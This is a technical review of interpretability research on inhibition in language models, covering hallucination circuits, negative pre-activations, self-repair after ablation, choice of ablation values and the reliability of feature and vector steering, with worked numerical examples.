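When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model towards saying it doesn't know. If the question is about a person or thing the model recognizes, features for known entities inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. This is disinhibition, because the known-entity features allow an answer by inhibiting the features that would have blocked it.

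The circuit can go wrong because recognizing a name isn't the same as knowing the fact in question. To see how, suppose the "can't answer" features have an activity of ReLU(3 − 4*k*), where *k* is the activity of the known-entity features:

| Question | *k* | "Can't answer" | Does the model know the fact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous athlete's sport | 1 | 0 | Yes | Correct answer |
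| A stranger's sport | 0 | 3 | No | The model declines |
| An obscure fact about a familiar person | 1 | 0 | No | Made-up answer |

In the last case, the familiar name switches off the "can't answer" features even though the model lacks the fact it needs. The model still has to produce a next word, and the most likely words are ones that would suit a person of that kind. For example, when asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized his name and gave the title of a famous paper he hadn't written.

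The researchers tested this explanation by activating the known-entity features for a name that the model didn't recognize. The model then named a sport that the person supposedly played instead of declining to answer. This shows that the circuit can cause made-up answers. The evidence covers one model and a small number of prompts, so it is unknown how many of the made-up answers in everyday use come from this circuit. The evidence also concerns questions the model can't answer, not refusals of harmful requests.

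*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) had earlier reported similar features in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs to find directions that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity. Steering along these directions could make the model decline questions about entities it recognized or invent details about ones it didn't. The SAEs were trained on the base model, but the directions also affected refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues take this to mean that chat training reused an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, so inhibition may affect which facts reach the output as well as whether the model declines.

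Attribution graphs are poorly suited to finding a circuit like this one, even though researchers used them to do so, because they leave out inactive features. For the famous athlete, the known-entity features contribute −4 to the "can't answer" features, which are then inactive and don't appear in the graph. For the stranger, the "can't answer" features do appear, but the known-entity features are inactive and contribute nothing. The inhibitory link is therefore missing from both graphs and would appear only in an intermediate case, such as *k* = 0.5, where both groups are active.

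To find a suppressive link, researchers have to compare prompts, inspect the weights between features or intervene on the features. In a 2025 review of circuit research, written by researchers at five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues observe that attribution graphs show why a model did one thing but not why it didn't do another. They list how to find important suppressive links as an open question.

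### Below zero doesn't mean off

In models with smooth activation functions, at least some neurons still affect the output after inhibition has pushed their pre-activations below zero, whereas a ReLU neuron would output zero. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, set every negative pre-activation to zero in about 1% of the neurons in each layer and left positive ones unchanged. The models' grammar became noticeably worse.

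They chose the neurons whose pre-activations differ most from a bell curve, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. These neurons respond very differently to nearly identical inputs. In Pythia 1.4B, for example, one of them separates "for" from "the" by giving both a negative pre-activation, one much further below zero than the other.

For example, SiLU turns a pre-activation of −1 into −0.27 and one of −5 into −0.03, so later layers receive different values. Setting both pre-activations to zero first makes both outputs zero, which removes that difference.

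SiLU reaches its minimum when the pre-activation is about −1.3. Below that point, lowering the pre-activation further raises the output back towards zero. The same inhibitory input can therefore lower or raise a neuron's output, depending on the neuron's starting pre-activation.

Kong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Perplexity doubled when they altered a selected 2% of the neurons in each layer of Llama and Mistral, or 5% in Qwen. Altering randomly chosen neurons did far less damage. Altering the selected 1% of neurons raised perplexity as much as altering about 20% of neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral when they started with the least unusual ones.

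This comparison matters because a badly damaged model might fail a grammar test for many reasons. Only the change to the selected neurons caused a large drop in accuracy on two sets of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The much broader change, which had the same effect on perplexity, left grammar mostly intact. The 2026 conference version of *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* also reports that the broader change did more harm on tests that don't involve grammar.

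The early layers were the most sensitive. In Llama, altering the selected neurons in just the first four layers raised the error rate by 20% on sentences with words like "ever", which need a context such as negation.

These results don't show that the model would need negative pre-activations if it had learned without them. Kong and colleagues altered trained models without training them further. When Shvetsov and colleagues switched an image classifier from GELU to ReLU, one more pass through the training data restored nearly all of its accuracy. A negative pre-activation also doesn't show which features, if any, are inhibiting the neuron. But a researcher who treats every neuron with a negative pre-activation as inactive will miss part of what current language models compute.

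A neuron's final activation can also be negative and still support the model's answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They highlight 23 neurons, all of which contribute positively to the scores of the model's most likely answers. Thirteen of these neurons have negative activations, so raising any of those activations would reduce the scores.

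### What the counts show

We can't use Arora and colleagues' circuit to judge how common inhibition is, because their method kept only neurons that contributed positively to the model's top five scores. It would have excluded a neuron that lowered those scores, however strong the effect. McDougall and colleagues had warned in 2023 that methods designed to find only helpful components will miss the negative ones.

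One study applied motif analysis, a technique from systems biology, to 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Motif analysis counts small wiring patterns in a graph and compares the totals with those in randomly rewired graphs. The most overrepresented pattern was the feedforward loop, in which one feature affects another both directly and through a third. It was more common than expected by chance in all 99 graphs.

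These totals don't distinguish excitatory from inhibitory links. The analysis used the signs of links only when tracing individual loops, including six of the strongest in a graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Each of the six has three links, and only one of the 18 links was inhibitory. It belongs to a loop that promotes capital cities in general. The loop's first feature excites the last through an intermediate feature but also inhibits it directly, which holds back the general response while other loops promote "Austin".

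The analysis picked these loops for their strength, so one in 18 isn't an estimate of how common inhibitory links are. Even a complete count of signs in the 99 graphs would miss the links that turn their targets off completely. In another of these graphs, for a question about making a bomb, a feature for controversial subjects lowered the score of a refusal, but stronger features outweighed it.

The clearest measurement is still the 45% that Skianis and colleagues found in their differential Backpack, the model that can give negative weights to the senses of a word. The model's design helps explain this figure. For each sense, the model computes two sets of positive weights that each sum to 1. It then multiplies the second set by λ, a number it learns for that sense, and subtracts the result from the first set. The final weights therefore sum to 1 − λ, so negative weights outweigh positive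 ones exactly when λ is greater than 1.

Since negative weights made up as much as 61% of the total for some senses, λ must have exceeded 1 for those senses. But keeping λ below 1 during training did not make predictions worse when the model had 16 senses per word, as in the main experiment, and raised perplexity by 0.32 when it had only four. Inhibition may therefore be more useful when a model has fewer senses per word.

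A large share of negative weights doesn't necessarily improve a model. Skianis and colleagues tried another way of producing negative weights, and 39% of the resulting weights were negative. That model's perplexity was 24.7, about the same as the 24.6 of the model with no negative weights, while the differential Backpack reached 23.5.

Inhibition through negative weights seems to be a general part of how this model combines words, not specifically a way to rule out the wrong meanings of ambiguous ones. The river sense of "bank" gets a weight of −0.50 in a financial context, but it also gets −0.10 in a context about rivers, so even the right sense is inhibited, though less strongly. When Skianis and colleagues removed the negative weights from the finished model, the loss rose slightly more after words with one meaning (by 2.45) than after words with eight or more (by 2.24).

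None of these results shows that most interactions in a language model are inhibitory. The closest figures to a model-wide inhibitory share are 45% of weight in the differential Backpack and, for negative weights in the tiny transformer described earlier, 31% of total effectiveness. These figures measure different things, and both are below half. Inhibitory interactions may be the majority in particular places, such as some of the Backpack's senses or the last layers of GPT-2. They may also be the majority in larger models as a whole, since the usual methods tend to miss effective inhibitory links.

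## How a network compensates when a component is removed

When researchers ablate part of a language model, the model's output often changes by less than that part's own contribution, because later components change in ways that partly make up for the loss. This is called self-repair. Some of it is disinhibition, in which a component that was suppressing the removed signal has less to suppress.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the difference between a component's direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to a token's score with everything after it held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the component and let the rest of the model respond. If an attention head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the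 rest of the model has restored 0.3.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early study of self-repair by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The team gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation). For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The team had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation could also disrupt later layers.

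Ablating attention layer 18, for example, caused attention layer 20 to raise the predicted token's score more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs that normally lower the predicted token's score also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Later attention layers contributed more to the compensation when an early layer was ablated, but by layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from MLPs suppressing the token less (disinhibition). Layer 23's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the compensation.

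The model's developers had trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so self-repair does not require dropout. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had suspected dropout as a cause when they found backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

### Telling a suppressor from a backup

Suppose a head adds 2 to a token's score. In one model, a later suppressor cancels 70% of whatever the head adds. In another, a later backup does nothing while the head is working but adds 1.4 when the head is removed.

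| | With a suppressor | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Ablate the head | 0 (down 0.6) | 1.4 (down 0.6) |
| Ablate the later component | 2 (up 1.4) | 2 (no change) |
| Ablate both | 0 (down 0.6) | 0 (down 2) |

Ablating the head lowers the score by 0.6 in both models, so the measured self-repair is 1.4 in both, even though no other component takes over the head's function in the model with the suppressor.

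If a suppressor cancels a share *c* of a head's direct contribution *D* to a token's score, ablating the head changes the score by only (1 − *c*)*D*. This change is 30% of the direct contribution when *c* is 0.7 and 10% when *c* is 0.9. If *c* is above 1, ablating a head that directly supports the token raises the token's score.

The smaller figure still correctly measures how much the score will fall if an engineer deletes the head. Deleting a head that is paired with a suppressor removes everything the pair contributed, but if the head has a backup, most of the ability survives.

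### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

When GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John, three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name. When researchers disable those three, eight backup heads copy the name more than before.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three main heads reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately, as expected from the backup column of the table.

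To test whether the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads while holding the backups at their normal output. The gap shrank by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had grown. It may have shrunk by less than 1.11 because other components compensated for the frozen backups.

McDougall and colleagues estimated that weaker copy suppression, a form of disinhibition, explains 39% of the self-repair in this task, so backups don't account for all of it.

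The backups' response also looks like disinhibition. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the activations that the main heads normally receive, the backups began copying names. Something between the two sets of heads evidently suppresses this ability in normal operation. Removing the main heads makes the backups more active, so the main heads are at least part of the cause and, by the causal definition, inhibit the backups. This may happen through a signal that the name no longer needs copying.

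An ability can also survive ablation without any backup. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated passage, in each of several models. This removed 3.6 to 63.7% of the benefit the models got from repetition. In four of the models, the effect of ablating these five heads plus the effect of ablating the rest of their group came to well over the effect of ablating the whole group at once. Backups would make the sum smaller than the effect of ablating the whole group, so the surviving ability may come from heads that were already contributing.

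### Repair through normalisation

Before computing its scores, a language model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size, *S*. Ablating a head often makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and everything that remains counts for more. No other component has to respond. For a head in the last layer with no later MLP to respond, Rushing and Nanda write the change in a token's score as

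(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the token's score is 12 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the score by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so normalisation restores nearly half of the head's contribution. If the ratio is 1.05, the change is 0.6 − 0.525 = +0.075, so the score rises even though the head was supporting the token and nothing was suppressing it.

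Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The figure is rough because they counted only the tokens on which each head had its largest direct effects and capped each token's share at 100%. They also describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. If a model restored 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation alone restored 30%, normalisation would account for half of the repair.

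Normalisation seems to matter less for the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. When Gong and colleagues kept it fixed, the heads' importance still grew about 80% as much.

Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that behave like the suppressor in the table. After they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, the neuron that did the most to restore a token's score had usually been lowering that score and now lowered it less. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases studied. But picking the most helpful of thousands of neurons on each token makes the response look more organised than it is. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

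Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. It varied greatly between tokens and sometimes restored more than the removed attention head had contributed.

### Evidence from newer models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation after all: later components are already opposing the signal before anyone removes it. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The team moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation towards their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much other components supported the right verdict, and found that this roughly followed a straight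 line:

contribution = *b* + *γλ*.

*λ* is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is fully reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its *γ* is negative, meaning that it contributes less when the core signal is stronger.

For one neuron in Gemma, *b* is about −0.22 and *γ* about −0.73. Its contribution is therefore about −0.95 in normal operation, −0.22 without the core signal and +0.51 with the signal reversed. The contribution becomes positive after the reversal because the neuron still opposes the core neurons, which now support the wrong verdict. Comparing only the first and last figures could wrongly suggest that a backup had switched on.

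Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. We can't infer from this how common counterweights are, because the team chose components whose output weights involve words for truth or falsehood. The straight line predicted intermediate steps fairly well, but a curve predicted them considerably better. The results suggest that components respond gradually rather than switching on only after a failure.

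In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested had clearly negative slopes. The copy-suppression head's slope was −0.89 and the seven slopes sum to −1.25, so this head accounts for about 71% of the response by this measure. This figure isn't directly comparable to McDougall and colleagues' 39%, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the outputs of only two copying heads and included effects that pass through later components. Five of the other six are backup heads. The backup heads' combined direct contribution was positive before any ablation, so a negative slope doesn't mean that a component was opposing the right answer.

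Ahmad and colleagues examined three neurons closely and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes in them. But they reversed signals instead of deleting them, and they point out that deletion is more likely to shrink the activations. Their results therefore don't exclude the normalisation effect that Rushing and Nanda found.

In newer models, components commonly oppose each other even without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 tends to partly reverse what the previous one added. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposites. When the researchers strengthened the earlier layer's output, the correction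 grew almost in proportion. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show this pattern, but GPT-2 still repairs itself, so self-repair doesn't depend on this pattern.

When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's output entirely, the next layer sometimes began to add some of the missing signal, especially early in the network. The next layer may be acting as a backup, but disinhibition could produce the same result. Suppose the previous layer normally writes 1 unit of the signal, and the next layer always adds 0.1 units and subtracts 0.3 times whatever the previous layer wrote. The next layer's net contribution is normally −0.2, and becomes +0.1 when the previous layer's output is removed.

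Ahmad and colleagues also cite Oskin, who found that the total push against the predicted token in 18 models was typically seven times the push towards it. This ratio measures effects on one token's score, not links between features. It may also depend on the chosen baseline, since only differences between scores affect predictions.

No study has divided all of the repair in one model among the mechanisms. Reduced suppression of the output accounts for 39% of the repair in the Mary and John task and nearly all of the response at layer 23 of Chinchilla. Disinhibition accounts for more of the repair if we also count backups that the removed component was inhibiting. Repair through normalisation isn't disinhibition, because it would happen even if no component inhibited another.

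### Choosing a replacement value

The result of an ablation also depends on whether researchers replace the component's output with zero, with its average (mean ablation) or with its output on another input (resample ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since a component's neutral value may be something else.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Its midpoint is 4, and the signal is the difference of 1 in either direction. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, the replacements give these values of *λ*:

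| Replacement | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | −4 | +4 |
| Mean (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from a true statement (5) | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from a false statement (3) | −1 | +1 |

Only mean ablation removes the neuron's signal on every statement. Zero ablation makes the signal four times as strong and also reverses it on true statements, so the signal stays correct only on false ones. A researcher using zero ablation would conclude that the neuron helps with true statements and hurts with false ones, though it helps equally with both. Resample ablation either leaves the signal unchanged or reverses it, so it removes the signal only on average over many samples.

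Mean ablation can go wrong on individual inputs too. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated its effect on two copying heads in GPT-2 Small, the typical value of *λ* was close to zero for both, but *λ* fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of sentence pairs for one head and 8% for the other. Mean ablation also leaves in place anything a component writes identically on every input, because the average includes it.

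The choice of replacement value also affects repair through normalisation. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation amplified the remaining activations on 91% of tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been supporting that token. Other heads showed little difference between the three methods.

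Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, is often the most disruptive way to remove a component from a language model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to preserve performance when it set the others to zero than when it replaced them with their averages. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) found that setting units to zero in image classifiers did much less damage than setting them to their mean. This may be because units with ReLU activations are often at zero anyway, but may rarely take their average value.

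*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares these methods with one that replaces a component with whichever constant harms the model's predictions least. This reduces the damage caused by an unsuitable replacement value, but it doesn't eliminate self-repair, because later components can still respond to the change.

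## Steering a model by changing one feature

To steer a model, an engineer usually adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + *α* × direction.

The number *α* is the dose. A positive dose strengthens the feature and a negative dose weakens it. Some researchers clamp the feature instead, holding it at a fixed value on every input. In both cases, researchers hope the behavior will change in the expected direction, roughly in proportion to the dose, and that little else will change.

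Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that steering often falls short of this. The evidence mostly points to causes such as choosing a bad feature or steering too strongly, though inhibition could cause several of the reported failures.

### How a change travels through the network

A steering change can reach the output directly or indirectly. Skip connections carry the added direction past the remaining layers to the output, where it raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others. The change can also reach the output indirectly, by making later features more or less active.

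The direct path can span several layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) examines a feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B that has a strong steering effect. Adding the same direction in earlier layers worked about as well.

Suppose that a steered feature *s* excites a target *t* directly and also inhibits a third feature, *m*, which itself inhibits *t*:

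*t* = ReLU(1 + 0.4*s* − 0.6*m*) and *m* = ReLU(0.8 − *s*).

Here *s* is the dose, so *s* = 0 is the unsteered model, in which *m* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.52.

| Dose | *m* | *t* | Change in *t* | Change in *t* if *m* stays at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.52 | −0.40 |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.02 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0.3 | 1.02 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| +1 | 0 | 1.40 | +0.88 | +0.40 |
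| +2 | 0 | 1.80 | +1.28 | +0.80 |

For small doses, *t* changes by 1 for each unit of *s*, with 0.4 coming from the direct path and 0.6 from disinhibition. At a dose of 0.8 the inhibitor *m* reaches zero, so there is no more inhibition to remove, and above that dose *t* rises by only 0.4 per unit. In the other direction, *t* reaches zero at a dose of −0.52 and can't fall further, so the response is neither linear nor symmetric.

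An engineer who tried only +0.5 and −0.5 would miss these effects, because those doses change *t* by equal and opposite amounts. A dose of +2 raises *t* by 1.28, not the 2 that extrapolating from the smaller doses would predict.

Asymmetry alone doesn't show that an inhibitor is involved, either. A target with no inhibitor, such as ReLU(0.52 + *s*), rises by 1 at a dose of +1 but falls by only 0.52 at −1, because it also can't go below zero. A better test is to hold the suspected inhibitor at its normal value while steering, as in the last column. The response is then linear over this range of doses.

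Inhibition can also reverse the effect of steering. Suppose the steered feature excites the inhibitor instead, so that *m* = ReLU(*s* + *c* − 0.8), where *c* depends on the input. On an input with *c* = 0, a dose of +0.5 leaves *m* at 0 and raises *t* from 1 to 1.2. On an input with *c* = 0.8, the same dose raises *m* to 0.5 and lowers *t* from 1 to 0.9. Even on the first input, *t* peaks at a dose of 0.8 and drops below its starting value once the dose exceeds 2.4.

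In principle, inhibition can make steering weaker than expected, uneven, or wrong in direction, but it is harder to establish whether this happens in practice.

### The same feature, different effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether a feature has the same effect in every context. They used three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, on the output of layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B. They removed one active feature at a time, in up to 64 contexts per feature, and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. They counted a feature's effect as consistent if these changes pointed in nearly the same direction in most contexts, measured by the average cosine similarity between the changes in each pair of contexts.

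Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction, scaled by how active the feature was. If the final effect varies in direction, that variation must therefore come from later computations.

This variation was typical. Hoang and colleagues had enough data to judge 10,632 features associated with a city's country, and only 25 of them had one consistent direction of effect. Between 14 and 36% of these features, depending on the SAE, showed some simpler structure, usually a handful of directions. They also examined 239 features that are active when the model copies or looks up something in the prompt, and three of those had a consistent direction.

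The lookup features still affected the model's performance. When the researchers removed nine of them together, accuracy on one task fell from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

The copying features have a simple explanation that doesn't involve inhibition. A feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to make different words more likely, so its effect can't be a fixed direction. For facts, the effect depends on how the prompt is phrased. Removing a feature for France might make another country more likely in one sentence and a language more likely in another.

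If an inhibitor simply reversed a feature's effect in some contexts, the effects would lie along one line, with opposite signs. Hoang and colleagues found this pattern in 14 of the 10,632 features. Inhibition could still contribute to the messier cases, since an inhibitor might reverse the effect on a few words while other words change for unrelated reasons.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added features to the activations instead of removing them, using a dose of 1 in the main experiments. For each feature, Duan compared its effect in single contexts with its average effect, using the cosine similarity and ignoring the sign. The layers remaining after the steered one may help explain the results:

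| Model | Layers remaining | Similarity to average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.21 to 0.22 |

The ranges cover groups of features that Duan expected to steer cleanly or badly. Effects were much less consistent when more layers followed the steered feature, as one would expect if indirect paths cause the variation. But the models also differ in size and SAE type, so steering the same model at several depths would be a fairer test.

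### How often steering pushes the wrong way

Many engineers steer with a direction computed from examples rather than with an SAE feature. A common method, contrastive activation addition, takes pairs of answers, one that shows a behavior and one that doesn't, and averages the differences in their activations to get a steering vector.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about the model's behavior and attitudes. They measured the score of the answer showing the behavior minus the score of the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it on about one third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

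These figures count every decrease, however small. A direction unrelated to the behavior should lower the difference about half the time, so a rate of 50% suggests that the vector did nothing useful, not that the model reliably reversed the change. If an inhibitory path had dominated in one of the sets, the rate there could have been well above 50%, but no set had a rate that high.

Braun and colleagues trace the failures to the vectors. Steering worked best when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and the vector cleanly separated the activations for the two kinds of answer. Suppose the difference along some direction is +1 for two examples and −1 for a third. The average is +0.33, so adding it moves the third example away from the behavior, even if no feature inhibits another.

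The choice of training prompts made less difference. Seven ways of writing them produced vectors that performed about equally well, even though some pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.07.

Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that one direction is often too simple to represent a behavior. *Curveball Steering* (2026) supports this. It divided the activations for one behavior into clusters, computed a vector for each, and found that these vectors differed substantially from the overall one.

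Both explanations rest on correlations with the shape of the activations. Neither study followed the change through later layers, so neither rules out inhibition on particular questions. But the explanations can predict which behaviors will be hard to steer without assuming any inhibition.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Engineers often choose a feature because it is active when a concept appears in the text. *AxBench* (2025) shows how poorly this can work. The benchmark covers 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. It separately tests how well a method detects a concept, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and whether the method can make the model mention the concept while answering an unrelated instruction.

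A language model rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with any zero gets zero, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction gets no credit.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
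| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept along one direction in the activations, was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

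In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling the model to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each one aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each one. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists.

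They then ablated features and counted how often the answer changed. Ablating 16 features from the top of both rankings changed it on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 such features changed it on 27%. Ablating an equally large set of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on 6%, and ablating random features changed it on 1%. The probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than the shared ones did. The probe's direction as a whole can influence the model, but most of the features closest to it seem to carry information that the model hardly uses for this answer.

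Of 800 answers, 86 flipped from "True" to "False" and four flipped from "False" to "True". As Tiwari and colleagues ablated more of the shared features, the share of changed answers peaked at about 96 features and then declined, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction and partly canceled the effect. They had ranked features by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign, which mixes features that favor "True" with features that favor "False". Both kinds can act on the output independently, so the cancellation isn't evidence that one inhibits the other.

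*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives a way to identify features that are useful for steering. It first finds the words that a feature's direction would make more likely if it acted directly on the output. A feature has a high input score if it is active on those words, and a high output score if strengthening it makes the model produce them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores steered poorly even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

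This fits the distinction between direct and indirect paths. A feature with a high output score has a direct path that produces the effect the engineer wants. If a feature only detects a concept, the effect of steering it depends on how later features use that information, which may include inhibition.

Detection can sometimes be a good guide, though. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench*, but below prompting. They also filtered features by output score, but removing this filter hardly reduced performance. Many of the earlier failures may therefore have come from wrong labels.

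The comparison with *AxBench* makes their method look somewhat better than it is, because they kept only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, whereas *AxBench* requires a feature for every concept on its list. Prompting also scored higher with their simpler labels.

In some systems, a feature's effect on the output closely matches what the feature detects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited images to give a driving model reasons to stop and identified the features that responded most. Strengthening those features directly also tended to make the model brake. They are in the part of the model that plans the car's path, so later features may have little opportunity to alter their effect.

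Steering a group of well-chosen features can work where steering a single feature doesn't. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped features in Gemma-2-2B by the concept they seemed to represent. To make the model name the capital of a different state, they ablated the features for the original state and amplified those for the new one. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. The rate was 77.8% for questions about authors and 18.9% for questions about painters.

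For each pair, Birardi and Paulo searched for the best dose and the best combination of features, so an engineer's first attempt would succeed less often. Changing the city, state and capital features together worked best in only 15% of cases, and a smaller set did better in the rest.

### Strength and side effects

Steering with a well-chosen feature can still fail if the strength is too high. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature for the health effects of coffee worked well at a strength of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the model's output at 8. Other coffee features had no visible effect below 10. Birardi and Paulo also found that the effect usually appears abruptly at some strength, and used this in their search. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted curves to the effect at different strengths and rejected a proportional relationship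 between the two.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried doses from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and personality traits. The trait usually became stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate dose and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell steadily throughout and were close to zero at the largest doses. A model that no longer writes sensible text can't express a personality, so general damage is enough to explain the trait's decline. An inhibitor that switches on at higher doses, as in the example above, would also produce such a curve.

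*AxBench* gives a hint that the layers after the steered one matter. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant. At the earlier layers tested, the concept's presence in the answers also rose and then fell as steering strength increased, while at the later layers it mostly kept rising. Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers in which indirect effects can arise, but also more in which damage can spread.

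*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of side effects. It compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2. Besides the presence of the concept, it measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, among other things. For most methods with adjustable strength, side effects grew as steering became more effective.

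No steering method beat prompting at expressing the concept without also causing more side effects. One of the strongest methods learns a direction and adjusts how strongly to apply it at each token. In the larger model, it raised the presence of the concept by 1.30 points on the two-point scale, more than prompting did, but its average loss across eleven measures was 0.12 on a normalized scale. The conclusion depended little on how the researchers weighted the measures. When they drew the weights uniformly at random, prompting kept its position in more than 99.8% of draws.

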